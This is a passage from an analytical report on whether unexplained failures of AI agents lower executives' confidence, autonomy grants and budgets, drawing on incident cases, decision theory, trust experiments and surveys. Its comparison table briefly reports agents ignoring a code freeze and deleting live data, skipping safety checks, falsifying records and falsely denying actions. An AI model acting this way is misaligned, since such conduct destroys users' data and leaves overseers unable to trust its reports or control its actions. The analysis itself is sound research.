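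The people who publish these accounts also have their own interests. A founder may prefer to blame a supplier, and a supplier may prefer to blame the way a customer set up its access. Crane criticised Cursor and Railway as well as the agent, and Amazon was responding to a newspaper. Grigorev's account is more persuasive in this respect because Grigorev accepts most of the blame.

METR has proposed that AI companies systematically log incidents in which agents act against their users' or developers' intentions, and investigate the most serious ones in depth, according to The Decoder. A complete log would give a much better idea of how common such incidents are. But if companies investigated only the serious ones, nobody would know how many of the minor ones could be explained. Companies could estimate this by also investigating a random sample of minor incidents, and a company could do so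 for its own agents without publishing anything.

### The cases compared

"Unknown" in this table means that the published accounts do not establish the answer. The people involved may know it.

| Case | Fault noticed | Cause known | Records | Agent's own account | What leaders did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | By 18 July | Access to live data: by 23 July. Why the agent ignored the freeze: unknown | Earlier version of the data survived; whether there was a full trace is unknown | Admitted the deletion; wrong about rollback | Replit offered a refund and separated the databases |
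| Amazon shopping tool, December 2025 | Around Christmas, by a merchant | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | During the deployment | By mid-March; exact date unknown | Set-up of the laptop and Terraform was decisive | Sound advice beforehand; later account unknown | Grigorev added safeguards; effect on later use of agents unknown |
| Amazon, 2 March 2026 | Unknown | Bad advice from an old wiki: probably this incident, public by 12 March. Role of AI disputed | Outdated wiki page; whether a log showed what the tool read is unknown | Original advice wrong; later account unknown | 90-day reset reported; Amazon denies new approval rules for AI users |
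| Amazon, 5 March 2026 | Apparently the same day | Code deployment: soon afterwards. Skipped approval: later in March | Formal change documentation missing | No agent known to be involved | Same reset |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | By the next day | By the next day | Deletion command known; recent backup unavailable at first | Admitted skipping checks; claim that it "guessed" untested | Railway delayed deletions; PocketOS's later use of agents unknown |
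| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | Unknown | Apparent motives: by 26 August | About 1,300 transcripts; some data missing or falsified | Reasoning useful, but some agents falsified records | OpenAI brought in outside investigators; effect on its use of agents unknown |
| OpenAI monitoring, October 2026 | First case unknown; second on 6 October | No satisfying explanation by 20 October | Enough to show how the agents interpreted their instructions | One false denial | Work on stronger monitoring and new tests; no cut reported |

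## Theory and experiments on trust after a failure

Experiments can hold the damage from a failure constant and so isolate the effect of not knowing its cause, which case reports can't do. Theories of choice and blame suggest why an unexplained failure might reduce confidence more than an explained one.

### What a company can't do without a cause

If the manufacturer never finds out why its agent paid an invoice twice, it can't tell how far the problem extends. Engineers could list the suppliers at risk if they knew the cause was, for example, the 50-row limit on the payment search. Without a known cause, every payment the agent has made is suspect, and so is any other work it does.

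The company also can't verify a repair. An engineer who knows about the row limit can change the search and replay the failed run. Otherwise, the only evidence that a repair worked is a period without failures. If the fault affects one payment in 5,000 at random, the company would have to process about 15,000 payments to have a 95% chance of seeing it again.

Nobody can assign responsibility either. The manufacturer's own staff wrote the search, one supplier provides the model, and another might run the payment system. Each can reasonably blame the others, so a finance director who wants a promise that the failure won't happen again doesn't know whom to ask.

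### Whether to expand the invoice agent

These difficulties can justify caution even in a perfectly rational leader. Suppose the manufacturer is deciding whether to extend the agent to all its subsidiaries. If the fault was local, such as a badly written search in one office, the company gains £400,000 by expanding. If the fault was general and will recur everywhere, it loses £600,000. If it doesn't expand, it gains and loses nothing.

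Let *p* be the probability that the fault was local. In thousands of pounds, the expected result of expanding is

400*p* − 600(1 − *p*) = 1,000*p* − 600.

Expanding has a positive expected value only if *p*, the probability that the fault was local, is greater than 0.6. At even odds, expanding would lose £100,000 on average, so the leader declines. With a perfect diagnosis, the leader would expand in the half of cases where the fault was local and decline in the rest, gaining £200,000 on average before the cost of the investigation.

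| Chance the fault was local | Expected result of expanding without a diagnosis | Best choice without a diagnosis | Expected result with a perfect diagnosis | Value of the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −£200,000 | Decline | £160,000 | £160,000 |
| 50% | −£100,000 | Decline | £200,000 | £200,000 |
| 60% | £0 | Either | £240,000 | £240,000 |
| 70% | £100,000 | Expand | £280,000 | £180,000 |
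| 90% | £300,000 | Expand | £360,000 | £60,000 |

The leader in this example is cautious only because the possible loss is large, not because of a dislike of AI, a fear of uncertainty or an overreaction to one bad payment. The threshold is the loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. If the loss were only £300,000, the threshold would fall to about 43%, and the leader would expand at even odds without knowing the cause. An unexplained failure therefore matters most where a recurrence would be expensive.

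Real diagnoses are imperfect. If an investigator is right 80% of the time for either kind of fault, the diagnosis is worth £100,000 at even odds. An investigator who is right 60% of the time or less adds no value, because even a verdict of "local" wouldn't raise the leader's confidence above the threshold.

Better diagnosis doesn't always lead to more expansion, either. At 70%, the leader expands without a diagnosis but declines in three cases out of ten with a perfect one, which leaves the company £180,000 better off on average. If researchers measured only whether companies expanded, they would count this as a loss of confidence.

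### Temporary and lasting causes

The example doesn't explain how a leader estimates a probability. Weiner (1985), in *An Attributional Theory of Achievement Motivation and Emotion*, proposed that people judge the causes of success and failure by three main properties: locus (whether the cause lies inside or outside the person), stability (whether it lasts) and controllability (whether anyone can change it). How much people change their expectations of success depends partly on how stable they think the cause is. A student who blames a failed exam on a cold is more likely to expect to pass next time than one who blames a lack of ability.

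The theory concerns people's own achievements, so applying it to software extends it beyond its original scope. Still, it suggests that leaders' reactions will depend on the explanation they receive. A smudged invoice is a temporary cause, so it shouldn't change expectations much. The row limit is a lasting cause, but the company can change it. A model's tendency to ignore missing data is also lasting, and the company may be unable to correct it. A leader who hears this last explanation could reasonably become less confident than one who hears no explanation.

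In the theory, people's reactions depend on the cause they perceive, which may not be the real one. If engineers find no cause, one leader may conclude that AI is unreliable, which is a lasting cause, while another may call the failure a glitch and forget about it. An unexplained failure could therefore leave confidence unharmed. *The Contributions of an Attribution Approach to Emotion and Motivation*, a later review by Weiner, describes the links between perceived causes, expectations and emotions as definitively replicable, although Weiner is assessing his own theory.

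### When the odds are unknown

A leader may also be unable to estimate the probability that the fault was local. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that many reasonable people treat unknown odds differently from known ones. In the best-known example, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on drawing red from the first urn than from the second, and they also prefer the first urn when betting on black.

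No set of probabilities can justify both choices. The first implies that the chance of drawing red from the unknown urn is below one half, and the second implies the same about black, yet the two chances must add up to one. Later researchers called this pattern ambiguity aversion. Ellsberg described the behaviour as "deliberate and orderly" and didn't regard it as a mistake.

Ellsberg proposed a rule that fits such choices. The decision-maker works out the expected result from the best estimate of the odds, then from the worst odds that seem reasonable, and takes a weighted average of the two. If ρ is the weight on the best estimate, the value of a choice is

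ρ × (result at the best estimate) + (1 − ρ) × (result at the worst reasonable odds).

Suppose a leader's best estimate is a 70% chance that the fault was local, but the evidence is so thin that 50% also seems reasonable. Expansion is worth £100,000 at 70% and minus £100,000 at 50%, so a leader who puts more than half the weight on the worst case declines. If better records narrowed the range to between 65% and 75%, expansion would be worth at least £50,000 and the leader would go ahead. Even an inconclusive investigation can therefore increase confidence by ruling out the worst possibilities, without changing the best estimate.

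However, ambiguity aversion seems to depend on comparison. In *Ambiguity aversion and comparative ignorance*, Fox and Tversky (1995) found it when people evaluated a clear bet and a vague one together, but it seemed to disappear when people evaluated only one. A manager who considers an unexplained failure on its own may therefore not be especially cautious, but may react more strongly in a budget round that lists the agent next to a new warehouse whose risks everyone understands.

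### People who see an algorithm make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports the most influential experiments on losing confidence in machines. In the first of its five studies, 361 people acted as admissions officers and predicted how well business students had performed. Some first saw the results of 15 predictions made by a statistical model, by themselves or by both, while a control group saw none. Everyone then chose whether their cash bonus would depend on the model's next ten predictions or their own.

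People who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it. On a five-point scale, their average confidence in the model was 2.49 if they had seen only its results and 2.63 if they had also seen their own, compared with 3.04 in the control group. Their confidence in their own predictions hardly changed when they saw their own mistakes, even though those mistakes were larger than the model's.

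The same pattern appeared in two online studies that asked people to rank American states by airline passengers, where human predictions had nearly twice as much error as the model's. Across all five studies, 610 of the 741 people who saw both sets of results saw the model do better. Those 610 people were still less likely to choose the model than people who hadn't seen it perform.

Some of the lost confidence was a reasonable correction. In the larger airline study, the control group expected the model to rank 30.4 of the 50 states exactly right, and people who had seen only its results expected 15.2. It ranked 6.0 exactly right. Seeing the model's mistakes made people's expectations more realistic, but many then chose a less accurate human forecaster. A company that replaces an agent with clerks after a failure can make the same mistake if it doesn't check how often the clerks make similar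 errors, such as paying an invoice twice.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people often prefer advice from an algorithm. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. All of them received the same advice, 163 pounds, but some were under the impression that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. The researchers measured

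weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess),

which is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it. The average was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for other people. In another experiment, 88% of participants chose to rely on an algorithm rather than another person, and 66% chose it over themselves.

The two sets of results are compatible. As Logg and colleagues point out, their participants hadn't seen the algorithm make mistakes, and people in the earlier control groups were also fairly willing to use an algorithm. People may therefore start with a good opinion of an algorithm and lose it when they see errors.

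None of these experiments compares explained errors with unexplained ones. They also involve predictions, where some error is unavoidable. A wrong guess about a student's career needs no special cause, unlike a double payment.

Giving people some control seems to help even without an explanation. In three further studies, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its predictions, even slightly (*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, 2016). A company might keep its managers' confidence by letting a clerk correct or reject the agent's payments. The clerk's changes may not improve the results, though, and the cause of the failure would remain unknown.

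### Experiments with generative AI and agents

Recent experiments suggest a milder reaction to errors. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn $0.50 if it drew the right diagram. The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five.

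A person who cared only about average winnings and expected the tool to keep failing at the same rate would bid about $0.45 after one error in ten and $0.25 after five in ten. Actual bids fell by much less. The comparison is rough because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted their ability to do so.

Anthis and colleagues expected errors on easy diagrams to reduce confidence more than errors on hard ones, because easy errors are surprising and make the tool seem unpredictable. The average bids were $0.23 after easy errors and $0.25 after hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. This is weak evidence against the idea that puzzling failures do extra harm. But participants could see which diagrams the tool had got wrong, whereas a finance director may not know which payments are at risk.

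In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced agent users to rate scenarios in which an agent departed from what its user wanted. Each person rated five of 23 kinds of failure, giving 365 ratings. People who had experienced a given kind of failure considered it less serious than those who had only imagined it, and their willingness to delegate again was 0.87 points higher on a five-point scale.

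Experience may have taught these users how to handle such failures. One participant described comparing versions of the code to see everything the agent had changed, discarding the changes and redoing the fix by hand, and was still "somewhat likely" to delegate again. People who gave up on agents after a bad failure may also be missing from the study, because Mittal and colleagues recruited people who already used agents often. Only 5% of the participants worked in management.

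### Explanations after a mistake

Most research on repairing trust concerns robots and chatbots. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) takes its figures for how trust varies with a robot's qualities from a 2021 analysis of 69 studies with 7,769 participants. The correlation with trust was 0.60 for reliability and 0.45 for transparency. A reliable robot therefore seems to earn more trust than a transparent one, though transparency in general isn't the same as explaining a particular failure.

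Explanations after failures have had mixed results. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) cites earlier research showing that detailed, specific explanations restore trust better than generic acknowledgements. *When Robots Say No* (2025) reports a navigation experiment in which blaming an outside cause repaired trust best and admitting an integrity problem repaired it least. This result fits Weiner's emphasis on the type of cause, and also gives suppliers a reason to blame their customers' settings.

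In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), a robot blames a wrong delivery on a smudge on its camera, then says that a staff member has cleaned the lens and the mistake won't recur. This makes it hard to isolate the effect of knowing the cause, because trust may recover due to the explanation, the temporary nature of the fault or the news that it was fixed. When a diagnosis fails, a leader usually has none of this information.

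*Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) reports a similar result for chatbots. When a chatbot corrected its own error, participants tended to blame incomplete information rather than incompetence, though some still trusted it less than before the error.

Explanations become less effective when failures recur. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* cites an experiment in which no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored trust after three failures. In construction-style tasks in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), 90% of participants would let the robot try again after one failure, but only 63% after two. Research cited in *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) found that trust falls more sharply when a robot breaks a promise than after simpler attempts at repair. An engineer who announces a repair before confirming the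 cause might therefore do more harm than one who admits to not knowing it yet.

The kind of error also affects how much trust people lose. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), which compared routine, empathic and explanatory apologies from chatbots, found complete or future loss of trust in 17.5% of reactions to invented information and 9.2% of reactions to ordinary factual errors.

### Persuasion without better judgement

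Explanations may rebuild confidence even when they are wrong, which is one objection to using them for that purpose. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* with five groups of 25 people who had finished high school. Each person judged eight AI answers to difficult science and maths problems, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. The table shows how often each group accepted the answers. The figures for wrong answers are calculated from the reported accuracy scores.

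| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 61% | 53% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that written reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. Their figures only partly support this. Full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and of wrong answers by only about two, so it did help people judge. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, and only showing arguments for and against clearly reduced acceptance of wrong ones. With groups this small, differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

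People without experience of AI may be easier to mislead. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), inexperienced participants who saw a text explanation switched to the AI's suggestion 76.7% of the time when it was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. The explanations barely helped them tell right suggestions from wrong ones. Many executives who receive reports on agent failures could be in a similar position.

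*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested counterfactual explanations, which describe how the input would have to change for the result to change. People relied on the AI significantly more when the explanations gave a range of values, but not when they gave a single value.

These experiments tested explanations of answers rather than failures, but an explanation of a failure could mislead a company in the same way. Suppose the chance that the fault was local is really 50%, and a fluent but unsupported report convinces the leader that it is 90%. The leader now expects expansion to gain £300,000, when on average it will lose £100,000, so the report has restored confidence but made the decision worse. A failure report that also presents the evidence against its diagnosis would be safer, though it might reassure fewer people.

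This weakens the claim that failed diagnosis lowers confidence, because a team that hasn't found the cause may still produce a convincing explanation.

### Better records and more visible failures

Better records could also lower confidence by revealing more failures. Suppose the agent makes 20 duplicate payments a month, and staff usually find two. The company then introduces full traces and automatic checks, which reveal 15. The agent is no worse than before, but the finance director's monthly report lists more than seven times as many failures.

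Dietvorst and colleagues note that people will be much more willing to use algorithms whose errors they don't see. Better records remove this advantage by making errors visible, and they may reveal the most worrying failures in particular. In Mittal and colleagues' study, the kinds of failure that users rated most severe also tended to be those they expected to be hardest to notice.

Explanations can have a similar effect. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) reviews research in which detailed explanations lowered trust by alerting people to a system's limitations. According to the review, this is a failure if the aim is to increase trust, but a success if it is to help people understand when not to trust the system.

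The finance director's loss of confidence may be a correction, because the agent was already making 20 mistakes a month. It would be an overreaction if the director compared the 15 newly visible errors with the clerks' known errors without checking the clerks' work as thoroughly. Confidence may recover once engineers use the records to fix what caused the errors.

A company that has just improved its records might therefore report lower confidence than one that knows little about its agents. Better diagnosis could still be helping even if a survey found no link, or a negative one, between observability and confidence. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same companies long enough to see whether confidence recovered after repairs.

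### From individual choices to committee budgets

Participants in these experiments mostly risk a few dollars on their own judgement, while executives who fund agents usually spend the company's money, hear about failures from others and have to defend their decisions. Experience may matter too. When Logg and colleagues gave forecasting tasks to 70 national security professionals and 301 members of the public, the professionals gave less weight to advice of any kind, which made their forecasts less accurate.

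Some differences would make a committee less sensitive to failures. Participants seemed more willing to bet on a model when the alternative was another person's forecast than when it was their own. Executives don't process invoices themselves, so they may be more forgiving of the agent than the clerks whose work it takes over.

Experiments with managers address other questions. Boston Consulting Group and Emma Wiles of Boston University gave more than 1,200 human resources and finance professionals a document containing several errors. Fortune (2026) reports that people who thought a named "AI employee" had written it found fewer errors than those who attributed it to an AI tool or a person. They also felt less accountable and tended to blame the agent. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* likewise describes their review as less careful. The result suggests that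 unclear responsibility can weaken oversight as well as confidence, since a manager who blames the agent may not look for the cause.

*Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (Merritt, Dominski and colleagues, 2026) uses a survey experiment with 2,000 British and American managers to examine whether middle managers hold back the adoption of AI. Adoption is closer to a decision about expansion, but the study still concerns individual managers. Such decisions may not depend only on beliefs about what AI can do. In a 2026 Harvard Business School study of 199 startup founders, summarised by Buteau in *AI delegation is a management choice, not a capability test*, adoption depended as much on the founders' willingness to delegate as on those beliefs.

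A committee's voting rule can change the outcome even if its members react as individuals do in a laboratory. Suppose each of five members has a 70% chance of supporting expansion after an unexplained failure, independently of the others. The committee would approve expansion 84% of the time under majority rule, but only 17% of the time if every member had a veto. Real members also influence one another, so a confident engineer or a worried finance director could sway the whole group.

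A more direct experiment would show groups of managers the same double payment by an agent and give each group the same budget to allocate. Some groups would learn that the cause was local and repaired, some that it was general, and some that nobody had found it. The experiment would need all three versions because comparing an unexplained failure only with a reassuring explanation would exaggerate the effect of not knowing the cause. The researchers could then measure how much money each group gave the agent and which payments the group still let it make without approval.

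## Surveys of executives on confidence, funding and expansion

Executives who control budgets answer surveys about agents, though most of the sponsors sell AI products or advice. The surveys measure four outcomes that reports often merge: stated trust (what executives tell researchers), autonomy (what companies let their agents do without approval), spending, and whether agent projects expand or end. A finance director might describe the invoice agent as unreliable and still leave its permissions unchanged.

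Some survey questions mix these outcomes. Fortune (2025) reported on a survey of 603 business and technology leaders by Harvard Business Review Analytic Services for Amazon Web Services and Workato, which sells automation software. The headline was that only 6% of companies trust AI agents, but 43% trusted agents with limited or routine tasks, and 39% restricted them to supervised uses or processes outside the core business, an answer that describes autonomy as much as trust.

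Figures can also change meaning as people repeat them. *The Six Challenges of Agentic AI and How to Overcome Them* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that 85% of enterprises are working on agents but only 5% have one in production that delivers a meaningful return. The VentureBeat article it links to appears to use the same 5% for companies that trust their agents enough to release them, which is a different measure because a trustworthy agent can still cost more than it saves.

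### VentureBeat's July and August surveys

VentureBeat, a technology news outlet, surveys its readers and panel members about agent reliability. In August 2026, 56% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents said they let agents make some changes to live systems without human review or were building towards this within a year. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) gives the July figure as 75%.

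| Answer | July 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Allow unreviewed production changes, or are building towards them | 75% | 56% |
| The same, among final purchasing decision-makers | 88% | 61% |
| Expect to keep human approval | 20% | 42% |
| Use OpenAI's evaluation tools | 31% | 59% |

The first three rows cover only organisations that deploy autonomous agents. About 118 of the 140 respondents in August were at such organisations. In random samples of this size, chance would rarely produce a 19-point fall. But the two groups of respondents were separate and self-selected, so the figures don't show that views changed at any particular company.

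The share of respondents who were final purchasing decision-makers rose from 44% in July to 53% in August. They were more willing than other respondents to allow unreviewed changes, so their larger share should have raised the August figure and can't explain the fall.

The near doubling in the use of OpenAI's tools is harder to interpret. Plumb suggests that companies still want automated tests but no longer want to rely on them alone to approve a change. That is reasonable, but few companies replace their testing software within a month. August's respondents may have come from different kinds of companies, which could also explain some of the fall in autonomy.

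The 56% combines the 32% who already allowed unreviewed changes for specific low-risk agents or changes and the 24% who were still working towards allowing them. A fall in the total could therefore mean that companies withdrew permission or only that they dropped plans to grant it.

VentureBeat's data don't establish why respondents became more cautious. One possible reason is that tests had missed failures. Among respondents whose organisations test before release, 61% reported at least one case in the previous 12 months where an agent or other language-model feature passed the tests and then caused a customer-facing failure. A company could know why each failure happened and still decide that a person should approve changes. Respondents may also have reacted to news such as July's break-in at Hugging Face. Plumb rules out a direct reaction to the essay in which Anthropic's chief executive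 called for slower AI development, because the essay came out in September.

Most respondents expected some reliability spending to grow despite the agents' loss of autonomy. Asked in August which reliability investment would grow most over the next year, 30% chose human review, 26% monitoring in production, 21% automated tests, and 11% safety and policy tests. Only 11% expected no increase. The question didn't cover spending on the agents themselves, but the answers show that a company can trust its agents less and still expect to spend more on supervising them.

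### Companies that had already had a failure

The July survey also compared companies by whether an agent had passed their tests and then failed customers. According to VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations*, companies that had experienced such a failure trusted automated tests much less than the others, but were moving faster towards removing human approval. Renascence's *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake* (2026), a consultancy's summary of the findings, reports that 85% of these companies were moving in that direction, compared with 75% of all organisations using autonomous agents.

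Companies that had experienced a failure therefore reported less trust in agents, as the claim implies, but gave them more autonomy, contrary to the claim. The failures may not have caused either difference. A company that runs 50 agents is more likely to have had at least one failure than a company that runs two, and it probably has stronger reasons to stop reviewing every change by hand. VentureBeat's comparison also doesn't separate explained failures from unexplained ones.

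In a June survey of 157 enterprises, published by Machine Learning Times, two-thirds already allowed changes based on automated tests alone or were working towards it, while one in twenty fully trusted the tests. The share with full trust rose to 13% of 108 enterprises in July. These percentages represent about eight people in June and 14 in July, so they are weak evidence of a trend.

### Incidents that reached the board

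IBM, which sells AI systems and consulting, commissioned a much larger survey about what happens when senior leaders hear of an incident. In September 2026, the polling firm Censuswide questioned 3,221 executives at organisations with at least 1,000 employees in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that four in five said an AI incident had reached their board or senior leadership in the previous year. Of those organisations, 40% changed their AI governance policy or framework in response.

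About a third of the organisations had therefore changed their policy after an incident. A new policy might set out who is responsible for an agent so that the company can use it more widely. A policy change is not necessarily a restriction on agents, and it is not a budget cut. Nordqvist also points out that an organisation that kept its policy may have retrained staff or changed its software.

IBM's definition of an incident covers agent failures, data exposure, wrong decisions by AI and security breaches. The survey shows that leaders often hear about AI incidents, but it does not show whether anyone could tell them the cause. Three-quarters of the executives still expected agents to have some decision-making autonomy by 2027, although only 37% said their governance was designed to scale with the use of agents.

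### Gartner's forecast of cancelled projects

In June 2025 the research firm Gartner predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. Inadequate risk controls might include poor records, but Gartner did not name unexplained failures as a separate cause.

Gartner's forecast has about a year left to run. In April 2026, Gartner (2026) reported a 20% failure rate for AI initiatives in infrastructure and operations, the teams that run a company's computer systems. This figure doesn't settle whether the forecast is right, because it covers a different set of projects, not all of which involved agents, and because a company may repair a failed project instead of cancelling it.

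Gartner also found that 57% of leaders in these teams had experienced at least one failure. This is compatible with the 20% failure rate, which counts initiatives rather than leaders. If each initiative had a 20% chance of failing, independently of the others, a leader with four initiatives would have a 1 − 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or 59%, chance of at least one failure. Many headlines about abandoned AI projects similarly count companies, so readers can't compare them directly with a forecast about projects.

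Gartner includes a loss of confidence in its explanation of the failures. Many leaders had expected AI to automate complex tasks or cut costs almost immediately, and when results didn't come quickly, "confidence drops and projects stall". This closely matches the last two steps in the claim. But the process Gartner describes starts with unrealistic expectations, and better traces would not have produced the expected savings any sooner.

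Companies can cancel a large share of their agent projects while their use of agents grows rapidly. A company could, for example, cancel four of its ten projects and greatly expand the other six. Rike and Buchanan report that Gartner expects the average Fortune 500 company to have more than 150,000 agents in production within two years.

### Other reasons for stopping

The best-known figure on failed projects is the 95% failure rate for company AI pilots given in a 2025 report by MIT's NANDA research initiative, which alarmed investors. Fortune (2025) emphasised organisational reasons for the failures. Companies that bought AI systems did better than those that built their own, and startups were much more likely to find that generative AI could pay for itself, perhaps because they have fewer entrenched processes.

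Unclear goals are another common reason for abandoning AI projects. Hale (2026), in *Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data*, reported that over half of firms had done so for this reason. If the manufacturer never decided whether its agent was supposed to save staff time or pay suppliers sooner, it could not judge from full traces whether the agent had succeeded.

Poor data can reduce trust in agents as well as the quality of their work. In July, *The trust problem with agentic AI is really a data problem* (Hale, 2026) covered a report that linked distrust of agents to poor data and rushed deployment. If an agent pays the wrong supplier because the company has two entries for the same name, a trace can help an engineer find the duplicate. But someone still has to clean up the supplier list, and a leader who learns how much of it is wrong may reasonably postpone expansion.

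Executives also often mention security and unreliable results. In a survey by the software company ChapsVision, 43% of respondents named reliability or invented answers as a barrier, 42% security and privacy, and 40% accuracy. ChapsVision's *The State of Enterprise Agentic AI in 2026* treats all three as forms of distrust in what agents produce. But an agent that often makes mistakes is unreliable even if people understand why it makes them, so these answers don't show that executives were worried about missing explanations.

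IBM's *Observability in the agentic era* offers the most direct support for opacity as an obstacle. It cites a 2025 IBM study in which 45% of executives named lack of visibility as a major roadblock to integrating agents. IBM sells observability tools, and the finding concerns obstacles in general, not decisions made after a failure. The 45% can't be ranked against ChapsVision's 43% for reliability because the two surveys had different respondents and answer options.

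The categories overlap too. A company that stops an agent after a data leak would probably give security as the reason, even if it would have kept the agent running if it could have found the leak. Surveys that offer only broad reasons could therefore understate the role of opacity. They could also overstate it if executives blame poor visibility when a project never had a clear purpose.

### When executives can stop a project

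An executive who loses confidence in an agent may lack the power to cut its funding. IBM and Oxford Economics surveyed 1,667 senior executives responsible for AI between April and June 2026. Only 18% had full control over AI investment decisions, according to EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions*. When performance measures pointed to a possible improvement, 29% said their organisations quickly adjusted decisions and resources, while 40% said their organisations discussed a decision but delayed action.

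Three-quarters of the executives said governance, risk or compliance had delayed AI-driven action. Some of these delays may arise because reviewers can't see how an agent works, but others may come from privacy checks or a slow committee.

IBM's figures also suggest that stopping projects can be a sign of good management. In the group it classified as "high-impact", 96% of respondents said they cut or end funding for projects that don't produce results, compared with 46% of the others. The high-impact group also reported measurable business results from 63% of its AI projects, compared with 43% for the others. IBM did not establish that cutting weak projects caused the better results.

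According to IBM, poor visibility of costs and results can leave money and staff with projects that no longer deserve them. IBM is referring to financial visibility, but poor traces of what an agent did could have a similar effect. If the manufacturer can't tell which duplicate payments its agent caused, it may underestimate the agent's cost and keep funding it, when better records would lead it to cut that funding.

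### Plans to use more agents

Most surveys that ask about the future find that companies plan to do more with agents. In a survey published by Anthropic, 57% of organisations already used agents for multi-stage work, and 81% planned to take on more complex uses in 2026. In *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026), a report by Deloitte, which sells consulting, 74% of leaders expected companies to rebuild nearly half of their business processes around agents within four years, and 61% expected most agents to be generally autonomous, with people overseeing them.

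Spending seems to be growing despite concerns about reliability. In ChapsVision's survey, 71% said they were investing "a lot". But these are sellers' surveys of impressions and plans, which companies can cancel. They also can't show how much spending would have grown with fewer failures. After a failure it couldn't explain, a company might raise its spending on agents by a fifth instead of doubling it, and a survey would still count it as increasing investment.

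### Agents withdrawn for lack of an audit trail

Sinch, which sells communications services to companies, ran the survey that comes closest to connecting an unexplained failure with a business decision. *The AI Production Paradox* (2026) reports the results of this January 2026 survey, which asked 2,527 leaders at director level or above in ten countries about agents that communicate with customers. Of the organisations with such agents in production, 74% had shut one down or rolled it back. The table shows the reasons they gave.

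| Has the organisation withdrawn an agent because of a governance failure? | Share |
|---|---|
| Yes, because of exposed personal data | 31% |
| Yes, because of invented answers or risk to the brand | 22% |
| Yes, because of lack of auditability | 16% |
| Yes, for another reason | 4% |
| No | 24% |
| Don't know | 2% |

In Sinch's *Production is where the real story starts* (2026), 16% of organisations with live agents attributed a rollback to lack of auditability, described as the inability to diagnose what went wrong. The paper applies the 16% to rollbacks, but the figure's base includes organisations that had never withdrawn an agent. Among those that had, the share is about 22%.

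The answer is also broader than Sinch's description. A bank might withdraw an agent because it can't prove to an auditor that the agent followed the rules, even if engineers know why it failed. CX Dive nevertheless reports the result as an inability to diagnose the failure. It quotes Forrester analyst Chuck Gahun, who lists missing traces and logs among companies' difficulties, along with data problems and wrong answers that lead to more wrong answers.

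Sinch's result suggests that some companies withdraw agents partly because of inadequate records. But a withdrawal can be brief. Greg Carlucci, a Gartner analyst, told CX Dive that the high rate of rollbacks was "almost" a positive, because it showed that companies were trying to get their agents right.

Sinch found almost no relationship between rollbacks and stated confidence. Nine in ten respondents were somewhat or very confident that their organisation was ready for agents that communicate with customers autonomously. Of these, 75% had experienced a rollback, compared with 74% of all respondents. Some leaders may not have known about their company's rollbacks, since 77% of technical leaders reported one, compared with 69% of business leaders.

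Organisations that described their guardrails as fully mature had a higher rollback rate, at 81%. Sinch attributes this to better monitoring, which would fit the earlier point that better records reveal more failures. Another possible explanation is that these organisations run more agents and so have more to withdraw.

Sinch doesn't publish separate budget plans for companies that withdrew an agent over auditability, but its other figures indicate that most of them were still planning to spend more on AI. About 62% of the 2,527 organisations surveyed, or roughly 1,570, had live agents, and 16% of those, or about 250, had withdrawn one over auditability. University of Georgia's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* reports that 98% of those surveyed were increasing AI investment in 2026, which leaves about 50 that were not. Even if all 50 were among the 250, four in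 five of the 250 would still have been planning to spend more. Rounding in the published percentages could lower this to just under three-quarters.

The regional results are similar. In Asia-Pacific, 19% named lack of auditability and 99% planned to increase investment, according to Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox*. In North America, the figures were 13% and 97%, according to Sinch's regional edition. Two regions are too few to establish a pattern, but these figures show no sign that companies with more auditability problems were less willing to invest.

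This is evidence against the strong claim that a company cuts its AI budget after a failure it can't explain. It doesn't rule out smaller effects, such as a smaller budget increase or a shift of money from agents to other kinds of AI. Trust, security and compliance was the largest spending category in Sinch's survey, so some of the new money may have paid for the missing records.

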